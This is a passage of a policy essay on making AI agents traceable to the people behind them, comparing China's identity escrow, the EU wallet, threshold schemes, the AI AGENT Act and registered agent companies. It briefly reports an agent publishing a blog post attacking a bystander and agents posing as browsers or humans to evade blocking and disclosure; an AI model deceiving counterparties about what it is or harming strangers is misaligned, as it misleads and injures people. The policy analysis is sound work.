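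Hiding users' identities from businesses weakens the other safeguards, as He and colleagues concede. A shop that bans a dishonest agent can't ban its owner, who can link a new agent and return with a clean record. As a partial remedy, the State Information Center can cut off all of a person's agents at once without anyone learning the person's name, but only when an authorised government agency formally requests it. It is still unsettled which agencies qualify and whether the person can appeal. Losing every agent could be a heavier penalty than a fine for someone who runs a business through them.

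### How much a service should record

A trace can only start from a record that ties the agent to the act. More detailed records kept by services give a court better evidence but expose more of what the user does.

| What the service keeps | What it shows about the phones | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No link to any agent | Least |
| One proof per session | This agent was connected that afternoon | When the agent visits |
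| One proof per request | This agent sent the request that placed the order | Every request the agent makes there |
| A signature on every message | This agent ordered twenty phones at this price | A signed copy of everything the agent wrote |

The Chinese system works request by request, at services that choose to demand proof. He and colleagues had not decided whether agents would also sign the contents of their messages. Those signatures could matter in court. If the buyer claims that the agent ordered two phones, a record of the request doesn't settle the dispute, and the wholesaler could have altered its own copy of the order. A sensible compromise would be to require signatures on orders and payments but keep no identity records of searches and price checks.

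Even without names, the records allow some profiling. An agent has the same address at every service, so companies that compare their records can follow it from one service to another. If it books one family's dental appointments, they may soon work out whose agent it is. The State Information Center can also link all of a person's agents, because they share one reference number.

### What the state can do, and whom a trace can miss

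The split protects well against thieves and dishonest officials because the State Information Center holds the agent records and the ministry holds the names. A hacker who copied only one set could not tell which person was behind an agent.

The system doesn't protect anyone from the Chinese state, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The state can lawfully compel both the Ministry of Public Security and the State Information Center to help identify a user. Only rules and procedures guard against improper requests or the tracing of thousands of people at once, and the system doesn't notify the people it helps to identify. The Ministry also runs China's police, so when the police investigate, their own ministry already has half of the information and they need only the State Information Center for the rest.

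Misuse would also be hard to detect. Each body can log its own step, but anyone able to combine the logs to check a whole trace could also identify people. He and colleagues recommend publishing statistics and giving an independent inspector access to both logs. Even simple totals could expose a problem, for example if the State Information Center had released 500 reference numbers in a month when legal orders covered only 300.

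One proposed test is that no country should adopt identity escrow unless its courts can credibly restrain the authority that does the tracing. The test's proponents decline to judge whether China passes. Critics have good reason to say it fails, because the Communist Party leads both the courts and the police there.

A trace can also end at a straw principal. The ministry checks each person only once, after which that person can link any number of agents. The shoe reseller had to pay fifty people because the shop sold one pair to each customer, but the phone fraudster needs only one person, perhaps a student who links the agent for 500 yuan. The trace would correctly name the student, who may know nothing about the phones. Police would then need ordinary detective work, such as finding out who rented the locker and who paid the student. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified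 identities, because earlier real-name systems all produced one.

### The same fraud with a European wallet

The European Union's digital identity wallet, created by a 2024 regulation, is an app that lets users hold their own credentials. These are signed details such as a name, an address and a date of birth, and the user can reveal one without the others. In one common format, the issuer calculates a short code from each detail and its own random number, then signs the list of codes. To prove their address, the user reveals the address and its random number. The business recalculates the code and finds it on the signed list, but cannot work out the other details from their codes.

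If the phone wholesaler asked only for proof that the buyer was an adult, its record would contain no name, and the wallet has no built-in way for an authority to recover one. The wholesaler would have to trace the buyer through payment records and internet addresses. It could avoid this by requiring a name before offering credit.

He and colleagues object that this makes accountability voluntary, because a user can choose to disclose nothing. That matters less for a seller, who can refuse to deal with a user who does so, than for a bystander like Shambaugh, who never agreed to deal with the agent and had no chance to set terms. He and colleagues also doubt that a user could make a separate choice for each of an agent's thousands of transactions. Users could set rules in advance, though, such as revealing a name only to a shop that is about to deliver something. The wallet is for people and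 businesses, and has no standard way to link an agent to either.

The wallet offers more protection from the state, mostly through law. The regulation forbids credential issuers, including governments, from obtaining data that would let them track how people use their credentials, but the technology doesn't fully enforce this. According to He and colleagues, a credential carries the same signature from its issuer each time the user presents it. An issuer that got a copy from a shop could recognise the signature and identify the customer.

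### Requiring several key-holders to agree

A third design encrypts the user's name and divides the power to decrypt it among several bodies, so the user can be traced only if enough of them take part. Cryptographers call this a threshold scheme.

Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three key-holders should be able to recover it. Each holder gets one point on a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7. On the line y = 4x + 7, the points could be (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Lines through a single point can cross the axis at any value, so one holder learns nothing about the secret. Any two holders can work out from their points that the line rises by 4 at each step, and follow it back to 7. Using a curve instead of a line can raise the requirement to three or more holders. Real schemes use enormous numbers, and the holders can decrypt one record without ever assembling the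 whole key.

For the twenty phones, the wholesaler's record would include the buyer's name in encrypted form. The key-holders might be a court, a data protection regulator, an ombudsman, a lawyers' association and a consumer group, and any three of them together could decrypt the name. If only two agreed, nobody could read it, even if a ministry ordered its release.

He and colleagues concede that such a scheme resists abuse better than their own. But they say adopting it would have meant rebuilding China's national identity service. It would also require many institutions to manage keys for a whole country, and a legitimate trace could stall if too few of them responded. In practice, they add, the state would probably appoint the key-holders.

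That last point may matter more than the mathematics. Suppose each agency or key-holder has a one-in-five chance of giving in to an improper demand, and each decides independently. Two agencies would both give in 4% of the time, while at least three of five key-holders would give in about 6% of the time. The threshold scheme is safer only if its holders are harder to pressure than the agencies, or if no single order can move them all, as one can with two agencies of the same government.

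| Design | What the wholesaler sees | How an authority gets the name | Protection from companies | Protection from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's split records | Proof of a verified person | Orders two government bodies to disclose | Strong | Weak |
| EU wallet | Whatever the user reveals | No built-in way | Depends on what companies insist on | Stronger, but mostly legal |
| Threshold scheme | An encrypted name | Enough key-holders agree | Strong | Depends on who holds the keys |

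He and colleagues favour escrow where companies are the greater danger to users, and the wallet where the state is. A government can judge which danger is greater for a country as a whole, but the answer differs between users. A shopper may worry mainly about advertisers, while a journalist in the same city worries about the police.

Tracing a user across borders is harder. If the wholesaler were in Lisbon, it would have to persuade a Chinese authority to act, and no agreement between countries yet covers agent identities. He et al. predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that agents will end up trading in separate blocs. Until such agreements exist, the wholesaler would do better to ask for payment before it ships the phones.

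## Would a general duty to disclose work?

China's system lets each business decide whether to demand proof that there is a person behind an agent. A legislature could instead require every agent to disclose itself to everyone it deals with. Two American proposals are partial steps towards such a duty. A Senate bill would register the providers of agents, and a plan by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would have agents act through registered companies.

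### What the AI AGENT Act would do

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* lists no other sponsor and shows that the bill went to the commerce committee. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

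The bill is mainly about competition. It would require large platforms to let customers bring an agent of their choice. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) compares it to the US rules that let telephone customers keep their number when they switch companies. The discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

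Suppose the traveller wants an agent to buy a suitcase on Amazon. Under the June draft, it would go like this:

1. The agent's provider registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The FTC may let providers register by attesting that they meet its terms.
2. The traveller authorises the agent for a limited purpose and can withdraw that permission later.
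3. The agent enters Amazon through an interface for agents and makes a "verifiable request" on the traveller's behalf. The FTC would write the rules on what makes a request verifiable.
4. Amazon lets the agent shop on the same terms as the traveller, though it may charge a reasonable fee for unusually heavy traffic.
5. The agent records what it does as it does it, and shows the traveller the record on request.

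Amazon could turn the agent away if its provider had not registered, if the agent had repeatedly facilitated fraud, or if the traveller had withdrawn consent. It could also refuse an agent that failed its security standards, but it would have to report the refusal to the FTC and give the provider 14 days to fix the problem. The provider could appeal.

Agents would also have to put their users' interests first. A provider would break this duty if its agent picked the $900 hotel room to earn a larger commission, and the provider could not waive the duty in its terms of service.

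An honest provider might not disclose that its agent is an AI because a site can easily block an agent that labels itself, as the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity showed. The bill offers such a provider a right of access in return for disclosure. But Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, points out that the bill does not address agents that work through the user's own browser, as Perplexity's does. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* describes registration as a condition of access to large platforms, but the draft itself makes it a condition of using the special interface. An agent that used the ordinary website without identifying itself would not clearly break any rule in the draft.

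Registration may also screen out fewer bad providers than its sponsor hopes. Warner's office wants to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, such as the quiz app that collected Facebook users' data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. But a dishonest provider could falsely attest to good behaviour. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, and the draft does not clearly require the agent to wait for the result.

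### Would agents have to name their users?

The June draft of Warner's bill does not expressly require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity, although CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reported that it would. The draft calls for standards to verify the agent's identity and registration status, and for a way to verify that a request comes on behalf of a user. On Amazon, this would probably tie the agent to the user's account, but the name on the account may be false.

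Descriptions of the bill as introduced do not mention a duty to name the user either. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) says that agents must make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation, which is proof of authority. Using the agents' entrance also reveals that the visitor is software, which is automation disclosure, but the platform would not necessarily learn the principal's name.

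The draft's record-keeping duty would do little to help someone harmed by an agent. The agent must show its records to the user, not to the other party, and it need not produce any that the user has told it to delete. A dishonest car dealer could order the agent to delete each day's messages, and a buyer's lawyer might then find nothing to subpoena.

The bill also would not settle when an agent binds its user or who bears the loss if an authenticated agent exceeds its authority, as Davis Wright Tremaine observes. The June draft leaves such problems to a group of federal agencies, which would propose ways to prevent harm to businesses from agents' fraud, misuse and mistakes.

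### A registered company for agents to act through

Arbel and colleagues would go much further. They propose the "A-corp" (short for algorithmic corporation), a company owned by identifiable people and run by AIs. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name. The owner would give the company's digital certificate to a managing AI, which could sign narrower permissions for other AIs. An action without a valid certificate would not count as the company's.

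A public registry would list each A-corp's public keys and could list what each of its agents may do. If the registry showed that the traveller's agent could spend at most $300, the hotel's software would reject the $900 booking, avoiding a dispute about apparent authority. The hotel would normally see only the A-corp, but investigators could get the human owner's name. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a card payment, where the shop sees a valid card and the bank knows whose it is.

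They expect many businesses to demand such credentials without any law, but give four reasons why this would not be enough:

- **Strangers** have no chance to ask. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it.
- **Deceptive agents** may present false credentials.
- **Complicit counterparties**, such as someone selling illegal goods, may want anonymity too.
- **Indifferent counterparties** may prefer not to check, because checking costs money and they cannot be blamed for what they did not know.

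Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law should eventually require agents to present credentials and businesses to check them. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused.

The point about strangers is persuasive. Scott Shambaugh could not have demanded a credential from the agent that attacked him, but a law could have required the website hosting its blog to demand one. The point about false credentials is a better argument for punishing forgery than for making everyone register.

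A registered company may also have no money to pay for harm its agent causes. Unlike a hotel taking a booking, a stranger harmed by the agent cannot ask for payment first. Arbel and colleagues would hold the company's owners responsible only where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. A mandate meant to ensure compensation would therefore need to require insurance or a minimum amount of capital.

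A more basic problem is that an agent could avoid every check by passing as a person, because Arbel and colleagues promise that people acting for themselves would face no new identity checks. It would be unfair to punish a business for failing to ask an apparent human for an A-corp's certificate. Closing that gap would mean asking human customers to prove that they are human, so the scheme depends on how well businesses can detect agents that don't disclose what they are.

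### Do payment checks already do the job?

Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to disclose that they are agents, but they think online sellers already get most of the information they need. A seller wants to know that it will be paid, so it asks for a card, and the bank either declines the purchase or guarantees payment. This works the same way whether a person or an agent enters the card number. An agent that tries to exceed its user's credit limit fails at the checkout, and many sites also require a login.

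This works well for the $112 running shoes. The shop gets its money and has a delivery address, so a law requiring the agent to announce itself would add little. Riedl and Desai acknowledge gaps where a service checks identity or payment late or not at all. A restaurant that takes free bookings gets no information about the customer from a bank. A supplier might spend days negotiating with an agent whose principal has lied about their identity and backs out before any payment system is involved.

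They would fill these gaps with better training and industry practice, and suggest that good practice may protect companies in court and make strict regulation less likely. Their example is eBay, which spent almost $20 million a year on an anti-counterfeiting system that no law required, and later won when the jeweller Tiffany sued it over fakes.

The payment argument is right about ordinary purchases, but it covers only one of the seller's worries. A bank's approval does not show that the user wanted a particular hotel room, and if the bank later reverses the charge, the hotel loses the money. Payment also does not help Amazon avoid charging advertisers for an agent's clicks. The argument does not apply at all when there is no purchase, as when an agent publishes a blog post accusing a stranger of prejudice.

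Where the worry is about money, though, a business can often protect itself by extending its payment checks. A restaurant that takes a deposit of £10 a seat is protected against no-shows without having to know whether a human or an agent made the booking. A disclosure law has to offer something a deposit cannot, such as the ability to turn away a reseller's bot before it books the table.

### Can anyone detect an agent that keeps quiet?

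Agents vary widely in how openly they identify themselves. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, six explicitly used labels like the Chrome browser's and home or local internet addresses. For 16, they found no clear statement of how the product handles websites' rules for bots or puzzles meant to keep bots out. The review relied on companies' documentation, so the products may behave differently in practice.

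*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) measured behaviour instead. The researchers planted distinctive pieces of text, called canary tokens, on web pages. If a chatbot later repeated one, they could work out which visitor had collected it. Duck.ai's text came through a bot with its own label. Text for Qwen and Reka came through visitors labelled as Googlebot, Google's search crawler, or as an ordinary Chrome browser. These systems were looking up pages rather than buying things, but a shop that relied on labels would have the same difficulty identifying its visitors.

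Websites can also try to detect agents from their behaviour, such as the typing and mouse movements that Wang and colleagues used. But when most customers are human, even a good detector can mistake many of them for agents.

Suppose a shop gets 100,000 orders a month and agents place 2,000 of them. (The 2% share is an assumption, though TollBit (2025), a company that charges bots for access to websites, reported that one visitor in 50 was AI.) A law requires agents to disclose themselves, and they do so on 80% of their orders, which leaves 400 undisclosed agent orders and 98,000 orders from people. The shop's detector catches 90% of the undisclosed agent orders and wrongly flags 1% of the orders from people. It flags 360 agent orders and 980 orders from people, so only 27% of its flags are correct.

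The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Silent agents | Agents flagged | People flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 400 | 360 | 980 | 27% |
| No agent discloses | 2,000 | 1,800 | 980 | 65% |
| 95% of agents disclose | 100 | 90 | 980 | 8% |
| Detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of people | 400 | 360 | 98 | 79% |
| Agents place 20% of orders | 4,000 | 3,600 | 800 | 82% |

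The more agents obey the disclosure law, the less likely a flag is to be correct, because fewer undisclosed agents remain while the number of people falsely flagged stays the same. Flags become more reliable as agents become more common, but they would become less reliable if undisclosed agents learned to imitate human typing.

A flag that is wrong three times in four may justify asking a customer to confirm an order, but it would be a poor reason to cancel the order and a worse reason to fine anyone. Even then, if one in twenty of the 980 people gives up when asked to confirm, the shop loses 49 orders a month to catch 360 agents, most of which were probably going to pay. People who use a screen reader or paste from a password manager might also be flagged more often than others.

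A regulator can avoid this problem by testing the products. It could subscribe to Muse or Comet, send the agent to a website the regulator controls and see how the agent identifies itself. The regulator would know that every visitor was an agent, so it could not accuse a human by mistake. This works for products on sale to the public, but not for agents built at home.

### What an honest agent loses

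Agents that disclose what they are can lose access to websites that turn agents away. TollBit reported a 336% rise over a year in the number of sites blocking or redirecting AI bots. The company profits when sites restrict bots, and its figure does not separate shopping agents from crawlers that collect text for training. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready shops are for agents, reports that a major network's default setting for new sites blocks anything the network identifies as an agent from pages with adverts.

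How much a provider loses also depends on whether it respects a site's refusal. According to *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), OpenAI says a site's robots.txt file may not apply when ChatGPT fetches a page at a user's request. Anthropic says its bots respect the file, with no exception for users' requests. A site might therefore have to use technical blocks to stop OpenAI's visits, while a line in robots.txt should be enough to stop Anthropic's.

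Suppose ten hotels offer a room, four of them block agents that identify themselves, and each hotel is equally likely to be the cheapest. An agent that identifies itself will miss the cheapest room 40% of the time, which gives its user a good reason to switch to one that poses as an ordinary Chrome browser. A disclosure law that most agents ignored would put the agents that identify themselves at a greater disadvantage.

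People may also treat a disclosed bot differently. In a field experiment published in 2019, Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to get sales calls from either human workers or a chatbot. The chatbot sold as much as proficient workers when it did not disclose that it was a bot, but disclosing this at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%. The drop was smaller when the chatbot disclosed later in the call. Also in 2019, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that bots playing a repeated game were better than people at getting human partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when the partners knew they were playing with bots.

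Both experiments predate today's agents, and Luo's chatbot was selling, whereas Muse is trying to buy. A restaurant with empty tables has less reason to hang up on a bot than someone getting an unwanted sales call does. Still, the drop in sales shows how much a company can gain by not disclosing that it uses a bot, and why it might not disclose this unless a law required it to.

There seems to be no similar field experiment on whether shops charge declared agents more. Shops could do so in principle, but they could also offer agents discounts, since an agent can compare forty hotels before booking one. Davis Wright Tremaine expects sellers to adjust their pages to influence agents, and a site that identifies a visitor as an agent can show it a different page from the one people see.

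The AI AGENT Act would help against blocking and might help with prices, because an agent could use a large platform on the same terms as its user. But it gives agents no right to access a small hotel's website. Goodman also notes that the European Union has found similar duties to provide access hard to enforce against Meta and Apple.

### What a small business could do with the information

If a caller says, "I'm an AI agent," a restaurant can understand that without any equipment. It can then ask the caller to confirm the party size, request a deposit or hang up. Spoken disclosure like this costs almost nothing and is the form of automation disclosure most useful to small businesses.

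On the web, the same business would need software to read an agent's signature and check it against a registry. Arbel and colleagues expect such a check to take well under a second, but someone has to install and maintain the software. Most small businesses would leave this to their booking platform, payment company or web host and would inherit its settings, such as the default blocking that *Get In, Decide, Prove* describes. A café owner who is willing to take orders from agents might never learn that the host was blocking them.

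Shared liability would be harsh on such a business. If the café could owe money for failing to check an A-corp's certificate, it might refuse every order it suspected came from software, and it would often be wrong. Any duty to check should fall on the platforms that handle millions of orders, which can also spread the cost.

### Agents that no company runs

The June draft of the AI AGENT Act treats people who run their own agents as providers. A hobbyist with an open-weight model on a home computer would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use Amazon's interface. The hobbyist would then have to make the agent protect the hobbyist's own privacy and keep records for the hobbyist to read. Self-attestation might keep the paperwork light, but most of these duties make little sense when the provider and the user are the same person.

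The definition stops providers from avoiding registration by selling software for customers to run themselves. It would not have helped Shambaugh much, because the person behind the agent that attacked him did not need a special interface to publish a blog, so nothing in the draft would clearly have required them to register. The A-corp plan would cover that kind of public action, but it would work only if the operator obeyed the law or the website detected that the visitor was software.

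Foreign providers are easier to hold to a registration requirement when their agents deal with a large American company. Amazon could refuse unregistered agents from any country, which would give a provider in Shenzhen the same reason to register as one in Seattle. Arbel and colleagues hope countries will eventually recognise each other's registries, as they do each other's companies. Neither idea helps much against a foreign agent that passes itself off as a person.

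### How similar duties have fared

Banks have had to check their customers' identities for decades, and Arbel and colleagues use those rules as a model. The duty falls on a limited number of licensed companies with a lot to lose. Banks sometimes neglect such duties, but a government can make them pay heavily for it. In 2024 TD Bank's American arm pleaded guilty to crimes that included failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering, and the group agreed to pay about $3 billion.

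Compliance is weaker among smaller intermediaries. For the book *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up anonymous companies. They sent more than 7,000 emails to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. International standards called for these firms to identify their clients, but in nearly half of the replies the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any. Companies that sell access to agents might behave the same way if nobody tested them.

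Britain opened a register of company owners in 2016 without checking the names that companies entered. Two years later, the campaign group Global Witness found more than 4,000 listed owners under the age of two. Britain began requiring identity checks in November 2025. A registry of AI agents that accepted unverified names would attract similar false entries, along with real people named in place of the agents' true principals.

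In 2021, the United States passed its own law requiring companies to disclose their owners. It would have covered about 32 million companies, many of them tiny, and it drew lawsuits and strong opposition from small businesses. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, which were nearly all of those covered. A-corps would burden ordinary people even more, since a household might have to register a company to have an AI agent book dinner.

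The closest American precedent for regulating customers' bots is the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, which bans evading ticket sellers' purchase limits but does not require bots to identify themselves. The FTC took more than four years to bring its first cases, against three New York brokers in January 2021. The judgments totaled over $31 million, but the brokers could not afford the full amount and paid $3.7 million. In August 2025 the FTC sued another broker, alleging that it had used thousands of accounts to buy nearly 380,000 tickets.

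The small number of cases could mean that the law deterred people or that the FTC rarely looked for violations. The size of the later case suggests that deterrence was weak. The brokers were also relatively easy targets, because they sold large numbers of tickets through known businesses. Someone who uses an agent to make one misleading phone call leaves much less evidence.

### What a mandate would cost

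The cost depends mostly on how many people have to register. If each of the first 10 million Americans to download Muse needed an A-corp, and the fees and paperwork came to $50 a year, the total would be $500 million a year for one product. If 300 providers registered instead, at $100,000 each, the total would be $30 million. These prices are invented, but the gap is so large that the conclusion would hold even if they were quite different.

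Agents also need technical standards that are not ready. Goodman lists reliable records of what an agent did and why, a dependable way to withdraw consent, and better security and privacy controls. She notes that there is currently no reliable way to explain an agent's reasoning. A duty to disclose could work without such an explanation, because a log of the agent's actions and the account behind them is enough to trace most transactions.

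Registration gives a government agency power over which agents people may use. If it removed a provider from the register, that provider's agents would lose access to the special interface on every large platform. Goodman worries about this because the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss commissioners at agencies like the FTC. An administration could threaten a provider whose owners it disliked. Clear grounds for removal, a quick appeal to a court, and a register limited to a few duties that anybody can test would reduce this risk.

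### Narrower duties

A legislature does not have to choose between silence and a registry of every agent. It could limit the duty in several ways.

| Duty applies | Dealings it would cover | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| To commercial providers only | Calls and bookings by products such as Muse | Agents that people build and run themselves |
| Above a value, such as $1,000 | Large orders, especially on credit | Free bookings, negotiations and published posts |
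| When the other party asks | Telephone calls, and websites with a way to ask | Anyone who does not think to ask |
| In named sectors | Finance or healthcare, for example | Most everyday shopping and publishing |

A value threshold would put the duty largely where businesses need it least, because expensive purchases usually go through a bank that has already checked the customer. Table bookings, bargaining and blog posts often involve no payment. A threshold based on how much credit the seller gives would make more sense, because it would cover the twenty phones shipped to a buyer who never paid and leave out a hotel room paid for in advance.

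A duty limited to named sectors has the opposite weakness. Arbel and colleagues suggest a lighter version of their plan for finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, for settings such as driving where strangers inevitably meet, and for industries where one side knows much more than the other. Regulators in these fields already inspect companies, and a mistake can do great harm. But banks already identify their customers, so they might gain little from being told a customer's name again, though they would gain proof that a particular agent had permission to act.

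A duty to answer truthfully when asked would impose little burden and is close to the law on human agents, who may usually keep quiet about a principal but may not lie. It would protect Dave Strauss, the restaurateur who asked a caller whether it was a bot, as well as consumers who call a company. Agents would not have to announce themselves to businesses that do not care. Websites would need a standard way to ask software the question. With such a standard, a web host could ask every visitor automatically, and the duty would become nearly universal online without a registry.

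A general duty to disclose would be easiest to enforce against commercial providers, because a regulator can use each product to call its own test line and check the agent's answers. When asked, an agent should have to say whether it is software. It is harder to decide whether the agent must also name its user, since a collector bidding for a painting may have a good reason for secrecy. The law could let the agent withhold the name and let the business refuse to deal with it.

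Traceability needs a separate duty, because an agent's truthful "yes, I'm an AI" does not help a restaurant collect a no-show fee. Providers could keep a record linking each significant action to a customer's account for, say, two years, which is longer than the one-year deadline for defamation claims in many states. They would release the record only on a court order, and users should not be able to delete it on demand, as they could with the records in the June draft. This would reduce privacy, but most providers already hold much of this information, and a retention rule could also require them to delete it after two years.

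These duties would not cover an agent running on someone's own computer with an open-weight model. Extending them to every such user would bring back the problems of detection and cost, for a group that is hard to find and mostly harmless. A legislature could instead make it an offence for anyone to have an agent deny being software in order to deceive. A prosecutor would still have to find the person responsible, but hobbyists would not have to register anything.
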